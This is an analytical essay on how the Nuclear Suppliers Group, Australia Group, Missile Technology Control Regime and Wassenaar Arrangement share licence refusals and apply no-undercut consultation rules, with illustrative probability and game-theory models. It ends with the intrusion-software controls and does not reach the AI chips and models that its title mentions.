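# Consultation and no-undercut rules in multilateral export control regimes, and whether they fit AI chips and models

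## Why one state's refusal depends on what other suppliers do

Multilateral export control regimes are informal groups of governments that coordinate their controls on exports of sensitive goods. The four regimes are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement. Together they cover the materials, machines and know-how that go into nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and conventional arms. The members of each regime agree on common lists of items to control, but each government decides for itself whether to allow a particular sale.

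A buyer whom one member of a regime turns away can take the same order to another member, which may not know of the refusal or may want the business anyway. Members therefore tell one another about the sales they refuse. In most regimes, they also expect a government to consult the refusing member before it approves essentially the same sale. This expectation is called a no-undercut rule, because approving such a sale undercuts the other member's refusal.

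The problem now extends to AI hardware. Since 2018 the United States has increasingly restricted sales of advanced semiconductors to China. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta, writing in June 2026 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), note that under President Biden these restrictions often went beyond the regimes' lists.

### Licences, lists and dual-use goods

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item, or controlled know-how, to a named buyer abroad. The exporter applies, officials review the item, the buyer and the declared use, and the government either grants the licence or formally refuses it, which is called a denial. Export controls traditionally apply to all destinations, whereas a trade sanction targets one state or end-user to change its behaviour, though governments increasingly blur the two.

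Most of the difficulty comes from dual-use items, which have ordinary civilian uses but can also help to make weapons. Inverters, for example, set the frequency of the current driving an electric motor and are used in lifts. A small class of inverters with a very high operating frequency is also suitable for gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. In 1979, a British official dealing with such goods described a choice between treating every export as sensitive, which would harm British industry, and accepting any reasonable-sounding end use, which would let some items reach a weapons programme.

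Regimes handle this with agreed control lists of items for which members require a licence. An entry usually sets a technical threshold, so that only the versions most useful for weapons need a licence. But buyers can then order items that fall just below the threshold. All four regimes have therefore added catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter or the government has reason to suspect a dangerous use. *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, a chapter of an online course, notes that catch-all controls depend heavily on intelligence and on the diligence of exporters. Two governments with identical lists can therefore treat the same order differently if only one has intelligence about the buyer.

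### Four regimes, no common licensing authority

| Regime | Founded | Subject | Members | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear items and related dual-use goods | 48 | Yes | Yes |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological weapons | 42 countries and the European Union | No | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction | 35 | No | Yes |
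| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and related dual-use goods | 42 | No | Yes |

Three of the membership figures date from 2026. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's figure comes from its description of itself, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulated in May as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The Australia Group's comes from its June plenary statement (2026), and Wassenaar's comes from *General Debate Statement* by Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat. *The multilateral export control regimes*, by Brockmann and Héau, gives the missile regime's membership as 35 at the end of 2023.

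China's absence from three of the four regimes matters because a supplier outside a regime has no obligation to consult its members. Accounts of why China is absent conflict. According to SIPRI, China applied to all three in the 2000s, but the applications stalled because members worried about its proliferation record. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) cites a diplomatic source in Vienna who said China had never applied to Wassenaar.

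None of the regimes is based on a treaty. Their guidelines are politically binding, and each member can choose to give them legal force through its own laws. Decisions require consensus, so a single member can hold up a change to a control list, as Russia has done in recent years. But consensus applies only to the lists and guidelines, and no regime votes on individual licences. The Nuclear Suppliers Group states that it takes no collective decisions on licence applications, and the Australia Group (2025) states that its members "determine proliferation risks for themselves". This is the principle of national discretion, and every consultation rule has to work within it.

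### From a veto to an exchange of refusals

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a stricter arrangement, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), to keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union and its allies. It too was informal, but each member had a veto over the others' exports. One member's refusal could therefore stop a sale by any of them, so members could not undercut each other as long as they followed the procedure. But the veto worked only on sales submitted for approval, and companies did not always follow the procedure. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway breached COCOM's rules by supplying the Soviet Union with eight computer-controlled machines for milling propellers.

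Nuclear suppliers did not copy the COCOM model. Seven of them began meeting in London in 1975, a year after India set off a nuclear explosion with the help of Canadian and American technology. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025), which draws on British government files, shows that French officials did not want a COCOM for nuclear technology. They would agree only to harmonise rules, so that no supplier could gain a commercial advantage by being laxer than the rest. The group agreed on a "trigger list" of items made specially for nuclear use, whose export would require international inspection. It did not settle how to handle dual-use goods, and the full group stopped meeting for more than thirteen years after September 1977.

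As early as 1976, Britain had signs that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters for a centrifuge programme, but no control list covered them. By October 1978 the government had decided to control the export of inverters from Britain. An official in the Department of Trade reluctantly agreed, because he doubted that the control would stop the programme and feared it would harm ordinary trade. Since the government was going ahead, he thought it essential to persuade other possible suppliers to do the same.

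So Britain approached five countries that it believed made suitable inverters (the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland), and then six more that it thought might be able to (Canada, Japan, Australia, Austria, Sweden and Italy). It did not approach a further group that could perhaps have made them too, including the Soviet Union, China, India, South Korea and Brazil. Some governments slowly and unevenly adopted controls on dual-use goods in the following years, but Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

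Stewart thinks the Nuclear Suppliers Group would likely have become a key forum for coordinating such controls if it had kept meeting. That is plausible, but his own evidence suggests that meetings alone would not have been enough, because suppliers that share an interest in stopping a sale may still have reasons not to tell each other about it. France preferred informal approaches over working through the group, and British officials were wary of involving the Soviet Union, which might have used the matter to draw Pakistan closer.

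The discovery of Iraq's clandestine nuclear weapons programme increased political support for new export rules. Iraq had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Much of its effort went into buying dual-use items that the suppliers' guidelines did not cover and using them to build trigger-list equipment that it could not easily buy. In an earlier edition of their self-description, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Australia* (1997), the suppliers called this a major impetus for their new rules. Officials already knew about the problem, as the inverter affair shows, but Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group that drafted the rules, credited the Gulf War with supplying the support for an early agreement.

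The group met again in The Hague in March 1991. A working group then held four meetings over nine months, and the members adopted guidelines for dual-use exports at a meeting in Warsaw that ended on 3 April 1992. They agreed to notify one another when they refused a dual-use export, and not to approve such a transfer without first consulting the state that had issued the notification. Unlike a COCOM member, the refusing state could not veto the export, and the final decision stayed with the government that held the new application. Notification and consultation still form the core of the system.

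After the Cold War, COCOM's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to dissolve it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. Russia, a former target of COCOM's controls, joined the negotiations for its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in September 1995, and the 33 founding states gave their final approval in July 1996. If members could have vetoed one another's exports, Russia and the United States could have blocked each other's sales.

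The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, reproduced in its *Basic Documents* (2015), makes each transfer "the sole responsibility of each Participating State" and states that one member's denial does not oblige the others to refuse. For the more sensitive dual-use items, a member that approves a transfer another has refused only has to report the approval afterwards. Wassenaar, which covers advanced electronics, therefore started with a weaker rule than the one nuclear suppliers had adopted four years earlier.

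### The arithmetic of asking again

A simple calculation shows how much a buyer gains from the freedom to try again. Suppose that a sale is one that any well-informed government would refuse, and that each supplier nevertheless approves it by mistake, or for want of information, with probability *p*. If the suppliers decide independently, all *n* of them refuse with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A buyer who is willing to ask every one of them therefore succeeds with probability

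1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each supplier independently has a 10% chance of allowing a sale (*p* = 0.1), a lone supplier blocks it 90% of the time, but with ten suppliers the sale goes through about 65% of the time.

| Suppliers the buyer can ask | Chance of success if each approves with probability 0.1 | Chance of success if each approves with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 6 | 47% | 6% |
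| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 12 | 72% | 11% |
| 42 | 99% | 34% |

The row for 6 suppliers represents Britain and the five other countries it believed made inverters, and the row for 12 adds the six countries it was unsure about. The last row treats all 42 Wassenaar members as possible sellers. To hold the buyer's overall chance at 10% with 42 independent suppliers, each would have to cut its own error rate to about 0.25%, or one mistaken approval in 400. Reaching that rate through national diligence alone would take a great deal of effort.

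Sharing refusals is another way to reduce the risk, because it makes later decisions depend on earlier ones. Suppose the first supplier errs with probability 0.1, but once it has refused and told the others, each of them errs with probability only 0.01. The buyer's chance with ten suppliers then falls from 65% to about 18%. With 42 it falls from 99% to about 40%, which is a large improvement but still a high risk. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a warning must be very persuasive to work in a large group, because even a small remaining chance of an undercut by each supplier adds up.

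The calculation's largest simplification is its assumption that suppliers decide independently. If they all had the same information and judged it the same way, the buyer's chance would stay at 10% however many it asked. Real suppliers fall somewhere between these two cases. In the paper that the IAEA circulated in 2026, the suppliers say that almost all refusals by members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside international inspection. Governments probably agree about such destinations more often than chance would predict, so the formula overstates the danger there. It is more accurate for an obscure trading company that only one intelligence service knows anything about.

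Not every member makes every item, so the relevant count is of governments whose companies can deliver it, which may be three or four for a specialised machine and several dozen for a common chemical. The count should also include suppliers outside the regime, which don't receive its notifications. The formula also holds *p* fixed, but a buyer can improve its chances by learning from a refusal and coming back with a new company name, a different stated use or a model just below the control threshold.

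### When refusing alone only loses the sale

So far the suppliers have made mistakes because they lacked information. A well-informed government may also approve a sale because it expects another supplier to make it otherwise. Imagine two suppliers, A and B, and a buyer who needs the item once. The sale is worth 2 to whoever makes it. If the buyer obtains the item from either supplier, both suffer a security loss worth 3. If both approve, each has an even chance of winning the order, and that chance is worth 1 on average. In each cell, A's result comes first.

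| | B refuses | B approves |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **A approves** | −1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Joint refusal is the best outcome for both. But if A is sure that B will approve, A does better to approve as well, because the harm will happen anyway and A may at least get the order. With these numbers, A should refuse if it thinks the chance of B approving is below 50%, and approve if it thinks the chance is above 50%. Two governments that would both rather refuse can therefore end up competing for the sale only because they mistrust each other. Consultation is a good remedy, because once B has refused and explained why, A has grounds to believe that B will not make the sale if A refuses too.

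If the sale is worth 4 instead of 2 and the harm stays at 3, a supplier that sells alone gains 1, compared with 0 from joint refusal. Approval is then the better choice whatever the other supplier does, even though both would still prefer joint refusal (0 each) to joint approval (−1 each). This is the prisoner's dilemma, and discussion alone does not solve it, because A can believe B's reasons and still gain by selling. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a veto like COCOM's or the expectation that B will retaliate by undercutting A next time.

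The outcome in this model depends on whether the sale is worth more to the seller than the harm it expects to suffer itself. A state next door to the buyer has more to fear from a missile than one on another continent, but the distant state's manufacturer may need the order just as badly. A consultation rule should therefore work best where the sale is worth little compared with the danger and the danger is widely shared, and worst where a large industry depends on sales whose risks fall mainly on others.

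The table shows a single encounter, but licensing officials deal with the same colleagues for years and can return favours and remember slights. This makes cooperation easier than the second set of numbers implies, provided members learn of undercuts when they happen. The table also treats each government as a single decision-maker, although a trade ministry and a foreign ministry may value the same sale very differently, as in the British argument over inverters.

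Both models also rest on the assumption that the sale is a bad one and that everyone would recognise this, which is often the point in dispute. The first government to refuse may have misread the evidence, and a rule that leads others to follow it will then shut a legitimate buyer out of the whole market. Governments may also have commercial reasons to obstruct a sale. COCOM's European members complained that Washington used the committee's procedures to delay their deals while it approved similar exports by American firms.

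## Reporting a refusal to the other members

The consultation procedure starts when a government refuses a licence and reports the refusal to the other members in a denial notification. The regimes differ in which refusals members should report, how soon, and in how much detail.

### Which refusals, and how soon

Wassenaar has the most detailed public rules, and they depend on how sensitive the item is. Its dual-use list has an annex called the Sensitive List, and the most critical items in that annex form the Very Sensitive List. Under its founding text, as it stood in July 2014, a member that refuses a licence for an item on either list should report that refusal individually, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. For all other dual-use items, members report refusals only twice a year and in aggregate. The secretariat's notes on amendments between 1996 and 2014 mention new names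 for the lists, adopted in 2003, but no change to these deadlines.

A member must report a refusal only if the reasons for it are relevant to the Arrangement's purposes, which centre on preventing destabilising build-ups of arms and military capabilities. The duty also covers only sales to states outside the Arrangement, so it applies when a member refuses to supply a Chinese company but not a Russian one, because Russia is a member. Members may send further notifications voluntarily and ask one another for more detail through diplomatic channels. For weapons, the procedures provide for six-monthly reports of deliveries but not of refusals.

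In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the duty to report a refusal applies to dual-use items. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Strulak, 1993) describes the arrangement that members adopted at the 1992 meeting, which Strulak chaired. It consisted of guidelines, a list of some 65 items, and a Memorandum of Understanding on implementation. A summary of a British government paper on the drafts, *Pages 43-44 from FCO 177-695* (2023), adds that the memorandum allowed subscribing governments to exclude other governments they considered undesirable. This power makes sense in an arrangement where participants share their refusals with one another.

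The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) set no deadline for notifying other members of a refusal, but they list an earlier refusal to the same end-user among the factors a government should weigh before approving a sale. The group's separate guidelines for specifically nuclear items call for particular restraint in sensitive transfers to a state if more than one government has an active notification against entities on that state's territory.

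The Australia Group requires countries that join to accept the confidentiality of its information exchange and to create a denial notification system that protects commercial secrets.

The fullest public comparison of the four systems is still *Nonproliferation* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The table combines the report's findings with Wassenaar's own rules.

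| Regime | Deadline for reporting a refusal | How notifications reached members in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | None | On paper, once a week |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | None | On paper, once a month |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | None, but notification should be "prompt" | Electronically, in two days on average |
| Wassenaar, Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Preferably 30 days, at most 60 | Electronically, speed unknown |
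| Wassenaar, other dual-use items | Twice a year, in aggregate | Electronically, speed unknown |

About 76% of the items on Wassenaar's dual-use list fell into the last row. According to GAO, these aggregate reports are due within 90 days after the end of each six-month period. If a member refused a sale in early January, the others might not hear of it until late September.

Wassenaar members also submit aggregate reports twice a year on the licences they grant for items on the two sensitive lists. The other regimes generally exchange only refusals, although nuclear suppliers agreed in a special 2008 arrangement to report the transfers they approve to India. American officials told GAO that Wassenaar's approval reports were too aggregated to show who had received what. In May 2002 the United States proposed that nuclear suppliers report approvals too, but other members worried about disclosing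 commercial information. One State Department official saw no need for such reports, because members police themselves and the system rests on trust.

### One notification, field by field

The Wassenaar text includes an indicative list of what an individual notification should contain. The example below follows that list, but all its details are invented, including the item number. Country A is a Wassenaar member, and countries B and C are not. The last column shows which information would also appear in the half-yearly report if the item were not on a sensitive list.

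| Field | Entry | In the half-yearly report? |
|---|---|---|
| From | Country A | Yes |
| Item number on the control list | 0.Z.9 | Yes |
| Short description | Thermal-imaging camera modules | Yes |
| Number of units | 40 | Yes |
| Consignee | Quay Nine Logistics, Country B | No |
| Intermediate consignee or agent (name, address, country) | Belmar Optical Trading, 14 Customs Road, Country B | No |
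| Ultimate consignee or end-user (name, address, country) | Tessel Survey Institute, 3 Mill Street, Country C | Country only |
| Stated end-use | Watching for forest fires | No |
| Reason for the denial | Risk of diversion to a military drone programme | Yes |
| Other relevant information | The agent tried to buy the same modules last year under another name | No |

Suppose Belmar now orders the same modules from a manufacturer in another member state. A licensing officer there can find the refusal by searching for Belmar, Tessel or the address on Customs Road. The officer can also see that the stated purpose last time involved forest fires, which is useful if the new application mentions border security.

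The half-yearly report would not help the officer in this way, because it gives the number of licences refused and the number of units but names no companies. The officer would learn only that Country A had refused to license the export of 40 camera modules to Country C because it feared diversion. The officer might then look more closely at all orders from Country C, but would not know that this buyer had already been refused elsewhere. For about three quarters of Wassenaar's dual-use items, members can therefore learn from its reporting which destinations have been refused, but not which companies.

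Even in the individual form, the indicative list has no field for the exporter's name, the price or the date of the refusal. A member may add them, since the list is only a guide, and there are obvious commercial reasons to leave out the name and price. Omitting the date matters more, because Wassenaar's notice of an undercut covers only refusals from the previous three years.

The reason for the denial is the most sensitive entry. "Risk of diversion" may rest on an intercepted message or an informant, and the refusing government is unlikely to describe either to 41 others. Recipients therefore get a conclusion without the evidence and have to ask if they want to know more. Members have tried to include more information in notifications, but nonproliferation experts told GAO that Russia had impeded agreement on this.

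### Who can read the notifications

Wassenaar members keep all this information confidential as privileged diplomatic communication, along with any use they make of it and any discussion among them. This encourages governments to be frank and protects companies' commercial secrets. It also means that a company like Tessel may never learn that members have shared its name, and the Wassenaar text gives it no way to see or challenge the entry. If the first government was wrong about the buyer, the other licensing offices all receive the same wrong information.

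The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has no formal secretariat. According to the group's self-description, circulated by the IAEA in 2026, Japan serves as the point of contact and distributes documents, while the United States is responsible for the electronic NSG Information Sharing System. Members, including China and Russia, therefore exchange notifications through a system run by the United States. Only members' delegates may use it, and they must agree at login to keep everything confidential. The helpdesk is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons design laboratory.

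GAO found that officials could retrieve electronic records much faster than paper ones. American officials could retrieve documents and notifications within minutes from the nuclear suppliers' system, set up around 1993, and from Wassenaar's, which most members had been using since January 2002. They could also search the nuclear system for signs that a country was trying to buy an item from several members. Retrieving the same kinds of records for the Australia Group and the missile regime took six months, because officials had to go through drawers of paper files by hand and new staff could not find what absent colleagues had filed. Those files would have been of little use to a licensing officer with a deadline of a few weeks.

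Electronic forms also made the notifications easier to compare. Wassenaar's paper reports had arrived in various formats, but the new system would not accept a form until the sender filled in its fields correctly. The Australia Group had looked into a system of its own, but American officials had reservations about security because much of the data that the group and the missile regime would share was classified.

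### Refusals that nobody reports

GAO found that between 45% and 65% of the members of each regime had never reported a refusal. The regimes then had between 33 and 40 members, so about 15 or more governments in each had reported none. GAO counted 951 notifications across all four regimes, and three countries had sent 66% of them.

These figures don't show whether half the members were breaking the rules, because GAO had no access to other countries' licensing records and could not tell a government that hid its refusals from one that had none. A small country with no makers of missile parts may go for years without an application to refuse. Officials offered this explanation, but they were guessing. An analysis of one regime's reporting in 2000 had recommended finding out why members sent so few notifications, but GAO saw no evidence that anyone had done so.

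In the best-documented case of unreported refusals, the United States refused 27 licences between 1996 and 2001 for items on the Australia Group's lists and reported none of the refusals to the group. The destinations included China, India and Syria, and fifteen of the refusals involved chemicals that can be used to make toxic agents. The State Department argued that it had no duty to report these refusals because the reasons for them were unrelated to chemical or biological weapons. The group's secretariat disagreed and said that members should report every refusal of a listed item, whatever the reason.

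The State Department's records weakened its argument because they showed that officials had reviewed 13 of the applications for exactly those weapons risks. The disagreement matters beyond the 27 licences. If a refusal is reportable only when it is made for certain reasons, the refusing government decides what the other members hear, and nobody can check its decision. Wassenaar's condition that the reasons be relevant to its purposes creates the same problem. A government that refuses a sale for several reasons, such as a military risk and a human rights concern, can classify the refusal either way.

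Some refusals never become formal decisions. Officials told GAO that several governments, including those of Australia, France and Japan, informally discouraged exporters from applying for licences that they would probably not get. This saves the company time and spares the ministry a dispute, but the other members don't learn that the buyer was turned away. The same happens when an exporter withdraws an application after a discouraging phone call, or when an office returns the application without a decision. A rule that covers only denied licences misses all of these cases, and a government that prefers informal discouragement will appear to have hardly any suspicious buyers.

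Reporting is also weak for refusals under catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group only encourage members to share these refusals, although a warning would help most in such cases. Every member requires a licence for a listed item, so an official will at least look at the order, but an unlisted item can leave without an application, and the exporting government may not know there is anything to check. Members' reluctance to share is understandable, because reporting such a refusal may reveal what the government knows about a buyer.

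The State Department replied that GAO's report had revealed no shortcomings of significance for nonproliferation. It argued that exchanges about trends, front companies and procurement methods were more valuable, and that weapons programmes obtained most of their listed items from countries outside the regimes, such as China and North Korea. GAO agreed that such exchanges were important, but answered that any picture of trends had to be built from individual licensing decisions. GAO's argument is stronger, because a pattern of front companies becomes visible only when someone can compare several governments' refusals.

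### Reports that arrive too late

Only Wassenaar's reporting had deadlines that an auditor could check. GAO found that between 1997 and 2001 members submitted their notifications on schedule about 36% of the time. In its summary, GAO wrote instead that about half of the members did not report on time. The secretariat objected that it was still entering old notifications into its database and that any analysis before early 2003 would be flawed, so the 36% figure is rough.

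GAO could not calculate reporting delays for the other regimes. Some nuclear suppliers gave the date of the refusal as the notification date, and others gave the date they sent the notification. American records for the missile regime showed only the month.

Part of the delay was deliberate, because the United States did not report a refusal until the exporter had appealed or given up the right to appeal. That is fair to the exporter, who might still get the licence, but it gives the buyer time to look for another supplier. In August 2002 Commerce Department officials recommended reporting as soon as the government told the exporter it intended to refuse. The State Department suggested either asking exporters to waive their appeals or sending the other members a provisional notice until the case was closed.

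The chair of one regime told GAO that even a month gave a country of concern more than enough time to find another source. By that standard, Wassenaar's 30-day target for reporting a refusal and its 60-day limit are both too long.

A calculation suggests that lateness can do more damage than patchy reporting. In the earlier example of ten suppliers, which err with probability 0.1 or, once warned, 0.01, the buyer succeeds about 18% of the time if every refusal reaches the others at once and about 65% if none does. Now suppose that each refusal reaches the others with probability *r*. Let *U*ₖ be the chance that the last *k* suppliers all refuse when no notification has gone out so far. Then *U*₀ = 1 and

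*U*ₖ = 0.9 × [*r* × 0.99ᵏ⁻¹ + (1 − *r*) × *U*ₖ₋₁].

With *r* = 0.5, *U*₁₀ is about 0.75, so the buyer succeeds about 25% of the time. Losing half of the notifications has surprisingly little effect, because a buyer who keeps asking collects more refusals, and a single report alerts every member that has yet to decide. But this holds only if the buyer asks one supplier after another. A buyer who applies to all ten in the same week can have ten decisions before the first notification arrives, which brings its chance of success back to 65%, even if every member that refuses reports it on day 60.

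The calculation also assumes that the missing reports are scattered at random. They probably aren't, because GAO's figures show that many governments had never reported anything. If a buyer tries only suppliers in those countries, the system will have no record of any refusal.

### Sharing information with rivals

Brockmann (2019), in *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls*, draws on interviews and briefings with 12 current and former regime delegates and officials, and reports that secure electronic systems have resolved some of the issues GAO raised in 2002. Members' reluctance to share is harder to fix with software. They have no obligation to disclose all their licensing information and intelligence, and they frequently withhold what they consider too sensitive for particular members to see. They share it with close partners instead, bilaterally or in smaller groups. Delegates often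 told Brockmann that geopolitics affected their governments' willingness to share with the whole membership.

Those interviews took place in 2019, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia still receives notifications sent to all members in every regime except the Australia Group. Because the notifications are confidential, outsiders cannot count how many governments still send them in full, but the war is unlikely to have made governments more open. A detailed notification about a drone-parts broker could show Russian officials which supply routes Western intelligence services are watching, and Russia might want to use the same broker.

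A government in this position can still report the refusal. It can send a notification with a bland reason and no additional information, and give the details to its allies separately. This follows the rules and protects its sources, but members who don't receive the details have to judge the buyer from little more than a name.

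## Deciding whether a new application matches an earlier refusal

When a licensing officer finds an earlier refusal that resembles a new application, the officer has to decide whether the two exports are "essentially identical", which is the regimes' test. If they are, the officer's government should consult the government that refused or, in Wassenaar, report any approval afterwards. Otherwise, it can decide alone.

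### What counts as essentially identical

The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) define when a new sale matches one already refused. A chemical or biological agent must be the same one, while dual-use equipment need only have "the same or similar specifications and performance". The sale must also be to the same consignee, the party to whom the exporter ships the goods. This last condition probably covers agents too, although the sentence, read strictly, applies it only to equipment. Under the strict reading, a refusal to sell a common chemical to one buyer would trigger a consultation over every later sale of it to anyone, which members are very unlikely to have intended.

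The definition leaves out quantity, price and purpose. A refusal to ship ten tonnes of a chemical therefore matches a later order from the same buyer for ten kilograms.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text uses the phrase "essentially identical transaction" without defining it. The phrase matters only for items on the two sensitive lists. A transaction arguably includes a quantity, a route and a purpose as well as an item and a buyer, so a government that would rather not report an undercut can point to a difference in any of them.

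The Australia Group's no-undercut policy excludes refusals made under catch-all controls. One likely reason is that the item is not on the common list, so the second government may not require a licence for it and may have no decision to postpone while it consults. As a result, one government after another may refuse a buyer an item just below the control thresholds without any of them having a duty to consult the others.

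A refusal also stops counting after a time. In the Australia Group, the duty to consult ends once the denial has "expired or been rescinded", but the guidelines do not set an expiry period. A government that misjudged a buyer can clear the buyer's name with the other members by rescinding the denial.

Wassenaar has a fixed limit of three years and no provision for rescinding a refusal. If country A refused a sale on 1 June 2023, country B should report approving an essentially identical sale in May 2026 but need not report doing so in July 2026. As the rule is worded, B should report the May approval even if A has changed its mind in the meantime. Any fixed limit is a compromise, because a weapons programme may be willing to wait three years, while a company with new owners may deserve to be reconsidered sooner.

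### Four applications that nearly match

In this invented example, country A has refused to let a manufacturer ship a 100-litre fermenter, a vessel for growing microbes, to Orrin Biologics. The company said it would use the fermenter to make animal vaccines. Country B, another member of the Australia Group, then receives one of the following applications.

| New application in country B | Same or similar item? | Same consignee? | Match under the Australia Group's definition? |
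|---|---|---|---|
| The same fermenter, for Orrin Foods, a sister company | Yes | No | No |
| A 90-litre fermenter, for Orrin Biologics | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| The same fermenter, shipped to a distributor that will resell it to Orrin Biologics | Yes | No | No |
| The same fermenter, for Orrin Biologics, now to grow baker's yeast | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sister company is a different legal person, so it escapes the test even if it shares an owner, a director and a loading dock with Orrin Biologics. Setting up such a company costs little compared with the equipment.

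Whether the weaker model matches the earlier refusal depends on the word "similar", for which the definition sets no margin. Most officials would probably accept 90 litres as similar to 100, but 50 is harder to judge. The lack of a margin matters a great deal for computer chips, which come in many versions that differ only slightly. There is no such latitude for chemicals, so a close chemical relative of the refused substance is a different item. If the weaker model falls below the control list's threshold, country B might not require a licence.

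Relying on the consignee can miss a sale through a distributor, because the exporter would ship the fermenter to the distributor even though Orrin Biologics would end up with it. This test can also match a sale to a buyer nobody has ever suspected. If A had originally refused a shipment to the distributor, a hospital's later purchase of the same model through that distributor would match the refusal.

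Changing the stated purpose does not stop an application from matching an earlier refusal. This is the definition's best feature, because the stated purpose is the easiest part of an application to rewrite, and a fermenter that can grow yeast can also grow pathogens.

Wassenaar doesn't define its phrase, so an official could defend either answer in all four cases. The notification form at least includes the names and addresses of agents and end-users, so the official can see the connection to Orrin. But the text doesn't specify which of these parties must be the same in both applications. The European Union has its own definition, which binds its member states.

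### The cost of a broader test

Members could close these gaps by widening the test to cover affiliates, distributors and anything in the same product category. But because nearly all applications are innocent, a wider test can produce far more false matches than real ones. Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications a year, of which 20 are attempts to get around another member's refusal. A narrow test, which requires the same name and almost the same model, catches 10 of the 20 and wrongly flags 5 innocent applications. A broad test catches 18 but wrongly flags about 300, or 3% of the innocent applications.

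| | Narrow test | Broad test |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion attempts caught, out of 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Innocent applications flagged | 5 | 299 |
| Consultations needed | 15 | 317 |
| Share of consultations that concern a real attempt | 67% | 6% |

The eight extra catches require 302 extra consultations, or about 38 each. These numbers are also invented, but the pattern will hold wherever real attempts are rare. Each consultation delays an exporter and takes up officials' time in two countries. The three countries that sent most of the notifications GAO counted would have had to answer most of the questions. Officials who know that 94% of their consultations are false alarms may start to treat them all as a formality.

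A partial solution is for governments to check every application against earlier refusals, but consult only when the application falls within the definition. The Australia Group's guidelines allow for this, because a government assessing any application for a listed item should consider whether anyone has previously refused a transfer to the end-user, and how credible the distributors and brokers are. An officer in country B should therefore take the refusal of Orrin Biologics into account in all four cases. But when the application falls outside the definition, B weighs the refusal without consulting A, and may know little about why A refused.

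### Who decides what a list entry covers

The test also assumes that both governments classify the item the same way. Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, points out that control lists rarely name products. The EU's list, for example, has no entry for "infrared cameras" but has one for cameras whose detector is of a particular kind, made of a particular material and sensitive to wavelengths between 8,000 and 14,000 nanometres. The exporter, the licensing officer and the customs officer each have to decide whether an item fits such a description.

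Translation adds to the problem, because members draft the lists in English. Evans reports that Wassenaar's entry on drones also covered model aircraft when translated into Russian, so members added a note to exclude them. An entry on parachutes mentioned both "rangers", an American term, and "paratroopers", a British one, until members settled on "parachutists" in 2009.

No regime has a body that can tell a member it has misread an entry. Russia and Ukraine even recorded in a Wassenaar footnote that they regard the dual-use list as a reference list to help select goods. The footnote also named France until 2009, when France asked the other members to remove its name.

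Some entries explicitly leave the judgement to governments. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Dual-Use List* (2015) exempts encryption products that are generally available to the public. It lets national authorities consider price, quantity, typical customers and the skill required when they decide which products qualify.

Differences in how members interpret a control list entry can defeat the no-undercut rule without anyone breaking it. If member A decides that an entry covers a product and refuses a licence, but member B decides that the entry does not cover it, B's exporter needs no licence. B therefore has no application to compare with A's refusal and does not consider itself to have undercut anyone.

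### The dispute over intrusion software

The best-documented disagreement about the meaning of an entry concerns hacking tools. The Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software against dissidents. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) reports that the British and French governments responded by negotiating two additions to Wassenaar's list in 2013, one covering systems for monitoring traffic on national internet networks and the other covering tools related to "intrusion software".

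The definition of intrusion software has two parts. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also do one of two things:

- extract data from the device, or modify data on it
- change the normal execution path of a program so that it runs instructions from outside.

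Members excluded debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, software that enforces digital copyright, and programs that owners install to track or recover their devices.

Members controlled the products used to make, deliver and run intrusion software, and the know-how for developing it, but not the software itself. John King, a British export control official, explained why in the Wassenaar Arrangement's slides *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). He said that each piece of intrusion software is different, and that if the software itself were controlled, anyone who took an infected computer abroad might be breaking the law.

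The table compares the 2013 entries with the text in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022).

| Entry | 2013 text | 2022 text |
|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5, systems and equipment | Items specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software | "Operation" and "communication" replaced by "command and control" |
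| 4.D.4, software | The same wording as 4.A.5 | The same change, plus an exception for software that only provides authorised updates |
| 4.E.1.c, technology | Technology for the "development" of intrusion software | The same, except for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" |

The 2013 text caused problems because people who defend computers use many of the same techniques as attackers. A researcher who finds a flaw often has to prove it is real by writing a short program that exploits it. Such a program may well defeat a protective countermeasure and make the computer run instructions from outside, which is enough to meet the definition. The researcher would then need a licence to send anyone abroad the know-how for writing the program.

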